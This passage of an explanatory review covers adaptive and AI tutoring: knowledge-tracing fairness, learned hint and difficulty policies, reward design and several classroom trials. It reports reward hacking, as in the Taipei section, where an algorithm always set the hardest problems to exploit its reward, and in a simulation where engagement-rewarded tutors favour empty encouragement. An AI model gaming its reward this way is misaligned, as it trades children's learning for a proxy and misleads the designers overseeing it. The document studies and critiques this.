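These warnings are good enough to prompt a change of teaching if a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of the child's time. Rodrigo and Beck found that confusion leads to wheel-spinning and that boredom has no causal link to it, which suggests that encouragement alone won't help much. EdSurge makes a similar point about students who lack the earlier ideas that a problem depends on. The tutor could take the child stuck on 1/2 + 1/3 back to cutting shapes into equal pieces, or tell her teacher that the exercises aren't working.

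Letting her stop would end the wasted practice, but the tutor should not record her stopping as mastery. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice system of CK-12, an American non-profit that publishes free school materials. The system ends a session after ten right answers, which need not be in a row. A child who guessed on every question, with four options each, would reach ten after about 40 questions, if the system had that many to give.

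### A model of the average child

Corbett and Anderson noticed in 1994 that when their model used the same parameter values for every student, it overestimated what weaker students knew. Those students got too little practice and did worse on the test than the model predicted. The model also underestimated what stronger students knew, so they got more practice than they needed. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used simulated students in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* to work out how large such errors could be.

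Doroudi and Brunskill fitted a single model to 200 simulated students. Half were slow learners, with a 0.05 chance of picking up the skill from each exercise, and half were fast learners, with a 0.3 chance. All of them had a 0.2 chance of answering wrongly when they knew the skill, and the same chance of guessing correctly when they didn't. The model estimated the chance of learning from each exercise at 0.096, which was too high for the slow learners and too low for the fast ones. It also estimated a 0.07 chance that a student knew the skill at the start, although none did.

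Putting these values into the tracing formulas shows what the averaging does to two children:

| Answers so far | Estimate with a slow learner's own values | Estimate with the averaged values | Estimate with a fast learner's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right from the start | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Five wrong, then two right | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

If a slow learner gets her first four answers right, the probability that she knows the skill is only 0.84, because she is less likely than a fast learner to have learned it so quickly and more likely to have been lucky. The averaged model gives 0.97, so the tutor passes her. If a fast learner gets five answers wrong and then two right, she has very probably just learned the skill, but the averaged model gives 0.76, so the tutor gives her more exercises.

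Doroudi and Brunskill then ran 5,000 students of each type through the averaged model. It passed 5.5% of the slow learners before they had learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners. Fast learners did an average of 5.1 exercises after learning the skill, and would have done 3.3 if the tutor had used their own values. A simpler rule, which passes anyone with three right answers in a row, passed 10.3% of the slow learners before they had learned the skill.

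A gap of 5 percentage points on one skill can grow over a course. If the errors on ten skills were independent, 43% of slow learners would move on with at least one skill unlearned, compared with 3% of fast learners. Still, the averaged model was much fairer than giving everyone the same worksheet. To get the gap as low as 5 points with a single worksheet, a teacher would have to set students an average of about 46 exercises they no longer needed.

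The obvious remedy is to estimate the values separately for each child. Yudelson and Koedinger (2013) calculated that this could improve learning by 7% to 11%, on a measure based on how much practice a better model would save or add. In the simulation, giving each group its own values reduced the share who passed without the skill to 3.0% among slow learners and 2.0% among fast ones. Requiring every child to give five right answers in a row instead of three also worked. Only 0.4% of slow learners then passed without the skill, but both groups did about ten unnecessary exercises.

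Fitting the model's values to each student does not always correct its estimates. Corbett and Anderson found that doing so improved predictions of test scores, but weaker students still tended to score lower even when the model put nearly everyone at mastery. Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that the model may have misrepresented how students learn. They simulated students who improved a little with each exercise instead of switching from not knowing a skill to knowing it, as the model assumes. Even with separate values for each group, Bayesian knowledge tracing classified slow learners as having mastered the skill when they had a 45% chance of getting the next question right, and fast learners when they had a 56% chance.

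An all-or-nothing model can fit gradual learning only by assuming a very high slip rate, here above 0.4. It then treats many wrong answers as slips by a child who knows the skill. A model of gradual learning that estimated each child's learning rate as she worked brought both groups to about 96%. With all-or-nothing learners, the same method passed almost nobody too early, but it gave slow learners an average of 19 unnecessary exercises and fast learners 10.

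How well the simulation applies to real classrooms depends on how much children's learning rates differ. Its fast learners were six times as quick as its slow ones. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* re-examines an earlier finding that students learn at very similar rates. If they do, averaging the learning value does less harm than the simulation suggests, and errors about what each child knows at the start matter more.

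### Who gains from a learned policy

Weaker students could also lose out when software learns from data how to respond to them. A policy trained to raise the average score may serve a small group badly, because the data contains few examples of what helps them. It may also find a way of teaching that suits only that group.

Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, found signs of the better outcome. They used a story to teach children in grades 3 to 5 about volume. An AI guide answered each message with a direct hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement or a smiley face, and software learned by trial and error which to choose. A control group did the same mathematics without the story or the guide. On an eight-point test, the 258 children with the guide gained 0.84 points on average and the 68 without it gained 0.44, but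 the difference was not statistically significant.

Children who had started with 0 to 2 points gained much more with the guide, 2.0 points on average. In a follow-up with 35 new children from a more varied population, the seven lowest scorers with the guide gained 2.3. Low scorers would be expected to gain more anyway, because some children score low on a first test through bad luck and a child who starts with 7 points can gain only one. Their gains should therefore be compared with those of low scorers in the control groups, but there were only about 14 of them in the first study and five in the second. The difference was statistically significant only in the follow-up, and not after correction for the number of comparisons. The control group also had no story, so any benefit may not have come from the learned choices.

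The learned policy treated children differently: it gave more direct hints to those with high starting scores, and more guiding prompts to low scorers who were anxious about mathematics. According to Schmucker and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Reinforcement Learning Personalization on Subgroups of Students* (Nie, Reuel and Brunskill, 2023) proposed a method for checking for such differences in the same tutor. The paper examined a policy's decisions and effects separately for students with different starting scores and levels of anxiety. Both decisions and effects need to be examined, because a policy can treat two groups differently and help both, or treat them identically and help only one.

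*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from a later trial with students learning Python, in which personalisation helped beginners most. The effect was 0.249 SD smaller for students who already knew some Python, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Students at higher-ranked schools did not gain detectably more than others, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the effects were equal.

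Who gains also depends on who uses the tutor. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) cites earlier studies of voluntary tutoring, which suggest that students who are already more engaged, or who face fewer obstacles, are sometimes more likely to seek help and benefit from it. So even a tutor that teaches weaker students well could widen the gap if they seldom use it.

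Personalising may hardly matter for some decisions. Schmucker and colleagues analysed data from a million CK-12 students to find out which hint or explanation worked best after a wrong answer. Some help worked better for some students than for others, but the differences were often too small for a personalised choice to beat giving everyone the single best option for that question. In those cases, a wrong estimate of a child's ability does little harm to the choice of hint, and giving everyone the same hint removes one way of treating groups unequally.

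Chatbot tutors can treat children differently because of what they type about themselves, such as their first language or where their family comes from. The tracing formulas don't receive this information. To test a chatbot for this problem, a tester can send it the same wrong answer, such as 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, and change only the child's stated background. The tester has to repeat each version many times because a chatbot's replies vary even when the message does not. If the explanations become simpler or the next questions easier when the background changes, the background is affecting the teaching. The tester also has to decide which differences are unfair. For example, a child who is new to English may benefit from plainer English but not from easier fractions.

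### Low estimates that come true

Many tutors also respond to a low estimate by asking easier questions, which could keep the estimate low. CK-12's system, for example, uses item response theory to choose questions that match a student's estimated ability.

Matching questions to a child's estimated ability does not by itself keep her at too low a level. Suppose her ability is 2 on the scale used by the Rasch model, but the tutor estimates it at 0 and sets questions of difficulty 0. She will get 88% of them right, while a child whose ability really was 0 would get 50%. Each right answer therefore multiplies the odds that her ability is 2 rather than 0 by 1.76, and each wrong answer divides them by about 4.2. After nine right answers and one wrong, the odds have risen about 39-fold, so the tutor raises its estimate and sets harder questions.

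The estimate stays low only if something blocks that correction. The tutor may never update the estimate, for example. In Ruan and colleagues' tutor, the two features that most influenced the guide's choices were the child's starting score and her anxiety score, both measured before the lesson. Her progress during the lesson had little or no effect on those choices. If a child did badly on the first test because she was tired, the policy would have treated her as a low scorer until the end. This would have changed her mix of hints but not her tasks, since every child worked through the same six.

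A tutor that underestimates a child may also withhold the work that would teach her. If it keeps her on halves and quarters while her classmates learn to add harder fractions, she won't practise problems like 5/6 + 7/8, and the tutor will collect no evidence about whether she could do them. After a month its low estimate may be correct, even though it was wrong at the start, partly because it kept her from practising. Checking the tutor's predictions against her later answers would then make its model of her look accurate.

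Tutors do place many children on easier work. *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) studied software that gave every student a diagnostic test and judged most to be well behind their grade. It put the average sixth grader two years behind in mathematics and the average eighth grader two and a half. Personalised work raised achievement by only 0.05 SD on average, which was not statistically significant. That result is consistent with self-confirming underestimates, but also with software that placed students correctly and taught them poorly. The average could also combine gains for children the test placed correctly with losses for those it placed too low.

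An experiment could separate these explanations. The tutor would randomly choose some of the children with low estimates and give them harder work, with help available, while the others continued as before. If the first group did better than the others on the same unaided test a month later, the low estimates had been holding them back. Without an experiment, a tutor can still occasionally ask a question well above the child's estimated level. One right answer to such a question is stronger evidence that the estimate is too low than several right answers to easy ones.

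## How a tutor chooses the next step and what it is rewarded for

A tutor needs more than an estimate of what a child knows to choose the next step. If it estimates a 0.6 chance that a girl can add fractions, it could set another problem, give a hint, show a worked example, go back to halves and quarters, or move on. The best choice depends on how each option would affect her, which the tutor has to predict, and on what its designers count as a good result.

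### Teaching as a decision under uncertainty

Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. It is a framework for making a series of choices when the thing that matters is hidden. For a fractions tutor, its parts are:

- State: what the girl really knows, which the tutor cannot see.
- Actions: the exercises, hints and explanations the tutor can give.
- Transitions: the probability that each action changes what she knows.
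- Observations: her answers, hint requests and response times.
- Reward: a number that the tutor receives after each step or at the end.

Because the state is hidden, the policy has to work from the learner model's estimate of it. The best policy π is the one with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that comes thirty steps later counts for only 4% of its value.

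Research on teaching helped to produce this framework. In *Where's The Reward?*, a talk on fifty years of such work, Doroudi traces the framework to Richard Smallwood's research on teaching machines in the 1960s. Edward Sondik, who worked out the general theory, wrote that Smallwood's results on teaching strategies had "prompted this research into the general problem".

Many tutors use a simpler version called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and a coin spent learning about one can't be spent on another. In a tutor, the machines might be five hints for the same question. The software tries each hint on many students and then gives everyone the hint with the best average result. A contextual bandit also uses information about the student, so it can give different hints to different children.

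Bandit algorithms evaluate each choice only by its immediate reward. Full reinforcement learning also accounts for how an action changes the value of later ones. A worked example might bring no immediate reward but make the next three exercises more useful, and only a method that counts later rewards would credit the example for that.

### Rewards that arrive late

People want a tutor to teach a girl to add fractions so that she can do it next month. The tutor would receive that result as a single test score, and only if someone tested her. By then she might have done thirty exercises and read a dozen hints, and the score would not show which of them had helped. Clicks and right answers arrive within seconds, and each one follows a particular action, so they are much easier for the tutor to learn from, whether or not they reflect the girl's learning.

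Some researchers have used the late reward anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) trained software to assign activities in an online course. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, they based the reward on the difference between each learner's test scores before and after the course. Their policy compared favourably with two simpler ones on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout taken together. But such a reward gives the software only one number per learner for a whole course.

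A reward can also leave out what happens after the lesson. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) simulates a student who never forgets, so mastery of each concept can rise from 0 to 3 but cannot fall. At each step the tutor can teach, quiz or review. It loses 1 point per step, gains 1 for a correct quiz answer, loses 0.2 for a wrong one, and receives 500 when every concept reaches level 3. The learned policy finished in 25 or 26 steps on average, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of the three actions.

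Hallmark set γ at 0.9, so the 500 points are worth about 40 at the outset if they arrive at step 25 and about 11 if they arrive at step 37. The reward therefore strongly favours finishing quickly and does not depend on what the student will remember. Hallmark found that the policy favoured quizzes, which can earn reward immediately, over review. But the shift was small. Quizzes made up 36% to 39% of actions instead of a third, and reviews made up about 30%. Extra quizzing is not obviously bad for memory either, since recalling something helps people retain it. The simulation mainly illustrates that review has no special value for a student who cannot forget, which follows from its design.

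*Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (Zhai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a better example, using a simulated vocabulary learner that forgets. Without a reward for retention, the tutor introduced more words in the first week (326, compared with 288 with the reward), but the learner scored lower on the final test (52, compared with 63).

### What a million students showed about hints

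Schmucker and colleagues had far more data than most designers. CK-12's practice system for middle- and high-school science shows a student one piece of help after a wrong answer and then lets her try again. Experts had written several pieces of help for most questions, including hints, lesson paragraphs, and keyword definitions. The system could also remove a wrong option, reveal the first letter of the answer, or give no help.

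Between August 2022 and May 2023, the system chose among these options at random 23.8 million times, for about a million students. Because the choice was random, differences in what students did next come from the help rather than from the kind of student who received it. The researchers analysed the 10,210 questions with enough data, which had a total of 43,355 pieces of help.

CK-12's designers wanted to increase knowledge and engagement but could observe neither. Together with the researchers, they listed seven outcomes that the system could record:

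- whether the second attempt was right
- an estimate of the student's ability, based on her first answers throughout the session
- whether she reached ten right answers
- the share of later questions she got right on the first try
- whether she got the next question right
- how quickly she answered later questions
- how confident she said she felt at the end

These outcomes can favour different help. The results for one biology question, on proteins in cell membranes, show how:

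| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second attempt | Ability estimate at the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.17 |
| Hint that "mono-" means single | 69% | 0.20 |
| Hint that "integral" means essential | 26% | −0.22 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77% | 0.09 |
| Definitions of two keywords | 26% | −0.23 |

The paragraph worked best for correcting the answer to the current question, but the hint about "mono-" worked best over the whole session. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of about 0.12, so with data from this question alone, the hint's lead over the paragraph could be chance. The other hint and the definitions, though written by experts, did no better than giving no help.

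The conflict also appears in 178 biology questions on which the choice of help made a detectable difference to ability. A policy trained only on second attempts got 67% of them right, with an average ability estimate of 0.25. A policy trained only on ability got 61% right but raised the estimate to 0.33. The team settled on a compromise:

reward = 0.4 × (second attempt right) + 0.6 × (ability estimate),

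where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the same questions, a policy trained on this reward got 64% of second attempts right and kept the ability estimate at 0.33.

The outcomes did not conflict much on most questions. Across the 1,336 biology questions analyzed, the policies trained on second attempts, on ability and on the combined reward were within one percentage point of each other on second attempts, and their ability estimates were nearly identical.

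Ability was also much harder to learn from. The average gap between the best and worst help for a question was 0.30 on the ability scale, but students' estimates varied with a standard deviation of 1.9. For second attempts, the gap was 23 percentage points and the standard deviation was 47. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting gaps of these sizes would require about 65 students per piece of help for second attempts and about 620 for ability. The ability estimate covers only a single practice session, and learning that lasts a month would probably be even harder to trace to one hint.

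The researchers therefore used the data to choose which outcome to optimise for each question. If one piece of help was reliably better on the combined reward, the policy chose it. Otherwise it chose the help that produced the most correct second attempts. For many questions, the evidence on the slower combined reward was too weak, so the tutor optimised the quickest outcome, success on the second attempt.

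Some of the resulting choices make a right answer more likely without teaching much. In biology, the policy removed a wrong option on 27% of multiple-choice questions and revealed the answer's first letter on nearly a third of the questions that required typing. On a question with four options, a student who has ruled out her first choice has a one-in-three chance of guessing right, and removing another wrong option raises it to one in two. That may keep her from giving up, which was one of the designers' aims, but it makes her right answer weaker evidence that the help taught her anything.

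In 2023, the team compared the learned policy with random help in more than 166,000 live practice sessions. Depending on the course, the learned policy raised the share of second attempts that were correct by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the share of sessions that reached ten correct answers by 1 to 4 points. In biology, the first measure rose from 58.5% with random help to 68.3%, the second rose from 67.6% to 71.2%, and the ability estimate rose by 0.15, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

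Random help is an easy baseline to beat because some of it was worse than no help. The researchers also used the recorded data to compare the learned policy with one that always showed the paragraph. The learned policy was ahead by 6 points on second attempts but by only 0.3 points on successful sessions. The researchers measured every outcome in the same session as the tutoring, and most questions tested recall, so the study cannot show whether students remembered more science a month later.

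Personalised help rarely beat giving every student the single best option, and it can do so only if the best help differs between students. If the paragraph beats the hint by 10 points for weaker students and by 2 points for stronger ones, everyone should still get the paragraph. Schmucker and colleagues examined about 7,500 pieces of help to see whether giving some students something other than the common choice would produce better results. They found a significant improvement for four, three on second attempts and one on ability.

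The study could have missed larger benefits, because detecting differences between groups of students takes even more data than detecting average effects. The researchers also lacked measures of some relevant traits, such as whether a student was gaming the system. Still, a designer with this much data would probably gain more by replacing the hints that don't work than by personalising which hint each student gets.

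### The Taipei trial

Choosing a hint belongs to the inner loop. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) reports a trial in the outer loop, where the policy chose the difficulty of the next problem. Ten high schools in Taipei offered a five-month Python course with video lectures, practice problems and a chatbot tutor. All students used the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed order of problems, from easy to hard within each module, and the other half to an order that the policy chose for each student.

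Right and wrong answers told the system little, because students kept resubmitting each program until it worked. A language model therefore counted the attempts that changed the program in a meaningful way, ignoring corrected typos and formatting. The learner model described each student in each module with three numbers: how many attempts she would need at first, how many she would still need after plenty of practice, and how fast she would get from one to the other. If E is the number of attempts she would need now on a standard problem, c the number she will eventually need and τ her learning speed, the model predicts that after the next problem she will need

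c + (E − c) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a)),

where a is the difficulty of that problem, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. Suppose E is 6, c is 2 and τ is 0.2. An easy problem would bring her down to 5.1 attempts and a very hard one to 3.7. The model thus assumes that harder problems always teach more.

The system estimated the three numbers with a particle filter, which keeps a list of possible students and a probability for each. Suppose the list has only two kinds of student, equally likely at first. The first kind would need 3.6 attempts on average to solve the next problem, and the second would need 9. If the real student needs four attempts, that result is 5.7 times as likely for the first kind as for the second under the model's formula, so the probability that she is the first kind rises from 50% to 85%. The real list came from earlier students' records, and a separate model set the starting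 probabilities by predicting whether each student was a fast or a slow learner.

A planner then chose the difficulty. For each of the four levels, it simulated 50 possible futures of ten problems, each starting with a problem at that level. It picked the level with the highest average total reward and repeated the calculation after every problem.

The reward in these simulations measured how closely a problem matched the difficulty the designers thought right for the student at that point, not how much the student learned. A perfect match earned 1 point, and each level of mismatch reduced the reward by 0.25. The target level started at easy and moved up one step each time the gap between E and c reached 60%, 40% and 20% of its original size. The designers chose these thresholds by hand, using pilot data and the theory that students learn best from problems slightly beyond what they can already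 do.

Even this carefully designed reward had a loophole. In simulations, a different learning algorithm trained on it ended up always setting the hardest problems, probably because the reward formulas favour doing so. For the student with E at 6, a very hard problem gets only 0.25 points the first time and 0.5 the second. But hard problems are assumed to teach quickly, so from the third problem onward "very hard" is the right level and gets the full point. Always choosing the hardest problem would therefore score 13.75 out of 15 for matching difficulty over 15 problems. The researchers had to penalise this algorithm for starting too hard. They used it only as a comparison in the simulations, not with students in the trial.

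Real beginners might not learn from very hard problems the way the model assumes. In the pilot, where some students received problems of random difficulty, harder problems seemed to help only those who already knew some Python. This is weak evidence because the analysis included only 28 students, but it doesn't support the assumption for beginners.

The trial tested whether matching difficulty in this way improves what students can do without the tutor. At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person with no digital devices. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with personalised problems scored 0.15 SD higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. A gain of 0.15 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

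The main analysis left out 154 students in their final year, whose course started early and was about half over before the policy was working. Excluding them is reasonable, but the researchers had not planned it when they registered the trial. With those students included, the gain was about 0.12 SD and no longer statistically significant.

Chung and colleagues equated the gain with six to nine months of schooling by dividing 0.15 SD by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in high-performing school systems typically gain in a year. Those yearly gains describe schooling in general, and a standard deviation on a Python exam, among students who have just taken the same course, may not represent the same amount of learning. The result also compares two orders of problems within one course, so it does not mean that the course itself was worth six to nine months. The exam result in standard deviations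 is more reliable than the conversion, which Chung told The Hechinger Report was "not a perfect estimate".

The students had volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their college applications. According to The Hechinger Report, many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents. Beginners gained the most, which is encouraging for students who start behind, but a motivated beginner in an optional course may respond differently from a ten-year-old who dislikes the tutor her school assigned.

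Students with personalised problems spent about an hour practising per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group, though they did not complete more problems. Chung and colleagues estimated how much of the exam gain was associated with this extra engagement. Total time on the platform accounted for 0.185 SD, more than the whole gain, and the number of attempts accounted for 0.149 SD. This left almost no gain that personalisation could have produced in other ways.

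As the researchers acknowledge, this does not prove that the extra time caused the gain, because they did not randomly assign practice time. More capable or determined students may both practise longer and score higher. The personalised problems were also harder on average, and harder problems take longer, so the extra time may reflect more demanding work rather than greater interest. Giving the fixed-order group enough extra problems to equalise practice time would help show whether the choice of problems mattered beyond the time they took. The result also would not justify rewarding a tutor for minutes of use, since a policy could increase those by assigning slow or tedious work.

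### When learned policies beat simpler ones

The Taipei study found a benefit from personalisation where CK-12 found little, but the two used different baselines. CK-12 compared personalised hints with the best common hint, which researchers had identified from hundreds of students' results. The Taipei study compared personalised difficulty with a conventional, unoptimised order. A fixed order based on the same kind of data as CK-12's might have closed some of the gap.

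Doroudi found that the choice of baseline matters across the field. His review covered 27 studies that tested a learned policy for ordering instruction against some alternative with real learners:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Learned policy significantly better | 14 |
| Significantly better only for learners below the median | 2 |
| Better than some baselines but not others | 2 |
| No significant difference | 9 |

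Seven of the 14 successful studies compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies. Beating a random order shows that order matters, but few teachers would use one. Two of the 14 did not optimise for learning.

Nine of the 14 involved concept learning or simple pairings, such as a foreign word and its translation. Psychologists have fairly good models of how people learn and forget such material, so a policy that plans with those models can be trusted to some extent. They know less about how children come to understand fractions, and a policy that plans with a wrong model can earn a high reward in simulation but teach badly in class.

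## Engagement as the goal

A tutor can teach a child only while she is using it, so designers have good reason to care about engagement, meaning minutes, sessions, messages and return visits. In the Taipei trial, the group that scored higher had also practised for longer. Engagement is also convenient to reward because the software can count it immediately. But a tutor can keep a child in an app for half an hour without making her think much or teaching her anything.

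### The five-percent problem

Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) describes a pattern in vendors' research, which reports gains for the small minority of students who use a program as recommended. Khan Academy studied students in 99 school districts and reported a gain of 0.26 SD in mathematics among those who used its program for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students did so. Studies of three competing programs found gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD among students who followed the recommendation, and Holt says those students were a similarly small minority.

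If the program caused the whole gain of 0.26 SD and did nothing for everyone else, the average gain across all students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 SD, which no district would notice in its results. The true effect may be even smaller, because students who are keen to learn mathematics are more likely to use the program and might have done well without it.

Lack of motivation is only one possible reason for low use. A Harvard study of DreamBox, one of the competing programs, found that use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Some programs also put children off. Stacy Marple, a researcher who has observed several of them, watched a seventh grader click on each answer in turn because she did not understand an instruction to "isolate the variable", and the program gave her no way to look it up. In another classroom, few students watched the videos that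 explained their mistakes, because the program counted a video as a hint and deducted points.

Newer AI tutors have the same difficulty. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor for elementary-school children. Some children were assigned to use it alone, and others had an adult to keep them engaged but not to teach them reading. Although the schools had set time aside, nearly half of the children assigned to work alone never used the tutor, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. According to LA School Report, the plan was for two 30-minute sessions. Adult support added one to four minutes of use a week, and reading scores did not improve.

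These trials provide little evidence on whether the tutor can teach reading, because hardly any child used it enough. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

### The Khanmigo trial

One way to get children to use a tutor is to put it in a lesson they have to attend. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, did this with Khanmigo for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023, gives students hints and questions instead of answers. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the schools included other practice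 software.

The students practised for 30 minutes a week on average, and in the second year those still attending the sessions averaged 45. Their mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 SD more per year than those of the other grades, though the two-year estimate fell just short of statistical significance. The extra gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, but the difference between the years could easily be chance.

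Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, preferred a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 SD. Khan founded Khan Academy, which did not design or run the trial. The larger figure adjusts for students who left the remedial sessions, often because their scores had improved. Students in the chosen grades spent an average of about 60% of the second year's terms in the sessions, and dividing 0.084 by 0.6 gives 0.14. This assumes that students stop benefiting as soon as they leave, so 0.14 is too high if they keep some of the benefit.

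No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial did not directly measure what the chatbot added. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared their results with estimates by Eames and colleagues (2026) for Khan Academy practice without the chatbot. Those estimates were 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that were best at turning practice into mastered skills. Students in the trial's second year practised for about 10.8 hours, so practice alone should have produced a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09 SD. The actual gain was 0.084 SD, which practice alone could explain, although both sets of estimates are imprecise and the chatbot may still have contributed something.

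The students' messages suggest why it may have added so little. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students in the second year to records of their exercises. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. (A session lasted from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.) The messages themselves were of five kinds:

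| Kind of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

The largest group is hard to interpret. In one exchange, Khanmigo asked a student how they had got 48, and the student replied "6 x 8". The question invited a short answer, and the student may or may not have thought about it. A tutor rewarded for the number of messages would get the same credit for this reply as for a click, an "idk" or a careful explanation.

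Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use partly to students' reluctance to seek help, which takes effort now but brings benefits later. The exercises may also have contributed by giving students little reason to understand a mistake after losing the mark. One student demanded the answer, saying there was "no point doing it again" because the exercise had already been marked wrong.

Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students messaged Khanmigo after Khan Academy made it easier to reach. Until January 2026, students had to click to open the chat; after that, it opened automatically. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised test, and students still had to write first. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to take part throughout practice, but the redesign reached schools after the trial. Khan told Chalkbeat that the experience had highlighted "how much motivation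 matters".

Between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026, students in the remedial sessions increased their practice from 42 to 48 minutes a week, but their conversations with Khanmigo stayed at about 2.6 a week. A school that looked only at minutes would have wrongly concluded that its AI tutor was becoming more popular. Students who mastered more skills per week tended to gain more on the test, but those who chatted more did not, once the analysis accounted for the skills they had mastered. Neither pattern proves cause, because students chose how much to practise and chat.

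The program may still have been worth buying. The licence cost about $15 per student per year, and the schools already employed the staff who ran the sessions. The trial is evidence for regular practice at a suitable level, but it provides little evidence either way about what a chatbot can teach a child who does talk to it.

### Two problems a week

Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor, reached a larger share of its students by requiring less work. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on a study that Jing Liu of the University of Maryland led among 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona. Teachers assigned the problems, and the tutor helped by text, by speech and by drawing on a shared whiteboard. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 SD higher on an end-of-year test than similar students who used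 Goblins less or not at all.

The study cannot show that Goblins caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned students to use it. Students who solved more problems may have been more motivated and scored higher anyway. A student's use also partly reflected how her teacher taught, since some teachers assigned Goblins to the whole class, some only to struggling students and some to nobody.

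The size of the difference is another reason for caution. Goblins advertises the result as the effect of "just 2 problems a week", which it says takes about five minutes. At that rate, 50 problems over the school year would take about two hours, and 0.11 SD would be a gain of roughly 0.05 SD per hour, about seven times that in the Tennessee trial. Many students did more than the minimum, so the true figure is lower, and help on problems chosen by a teacher may be unusually effective. But differences between the students probably explain some of the gap too. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

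Whether Goblins avoided the five-percent problem depends on how much use counts as enough. Half of the students met the standard of two problems a week, but only 6% used the site for half an hour a week, the amount Khan Academy recommends. Neither threshold is obviously right, since the useful amount depends on what a child does on the site.

Liu suspects that students used Goblins partly because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which talked back. The tutor also spoke Spanish and six other languages, and the site seemed to reach English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. An appealing tutor can clearly be good for a child, but some children may become attached to the character, and that risk grows when engineers reward the software for being appealing.

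### A simulated tutor rewarded for engagement

In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) simulated what can happen when they do. Their software taught 27 Python concepts to simulated students who were struggling, average or advanced. At each step the tutor chose one of eight actions: encourage the student, explain simply, explain in detail, give a hint, show an example, check knowledge, set an exercise or set a challenge. Olukola and Rahimi gave each action a "cognitive demand" from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge.

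Olukola and Rahimi deliberately built a worst case into their simulation, in which encouragement raises engagement more than any other action but teaches nothing. Encouraging a real child who is about to give up may help her learn more. The simulation can therefore show how a reward for engagement could lead a tutor to favor encouragement over teaching, but not how often this happens in real tutors.

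The study compared four tutors. The first was rewarded only for engagement and the second only for mastery, meaning the student's simulated knowledge. The third received a mixed reward, weighted 30% on engagement, 50% on mastery and 20% on whether the action suited the student. The fourth had the same mixed reward but had to obey two rules. It could teach only concepts whose prerequisites the student had mastered, and the average demand of its actions over any ten steps had to be at least 0.4.

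Olukola and Rahimi then measured how often each tutor broke three rules. One was the demand rule. Another required a minimum gain in mastery over every ten steps. The last was a balance rule, under which the engagement reward, after rescaling, could be at most 1.2 times the mastery reward. They combined the results into an index of how severe the reward hacking was:

index = (R / R_max) × √((p² + d² + b²) / 3),

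where R is the tutor's total reward, R_max is the highest total that any of the four tutors earned, and p, d and b are the shares of checks in which it broke the progress, demand and balance rules. A tutor scores high on the index only if it collects a lot of reward and also breaks the rules often.

For the tutor with enforced rules, p was 0.214, d was 0.058 and b was 0.345, so the square root is 0.237. Its reward was 64.4 against a maximum of 148.8, a ratio of 0.433. The index is therefore 0.433 × 0.237, or about 0.10.

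| Tutor | Share of steps spent encouraging | Reward relative to the highest | Rule-breaking score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
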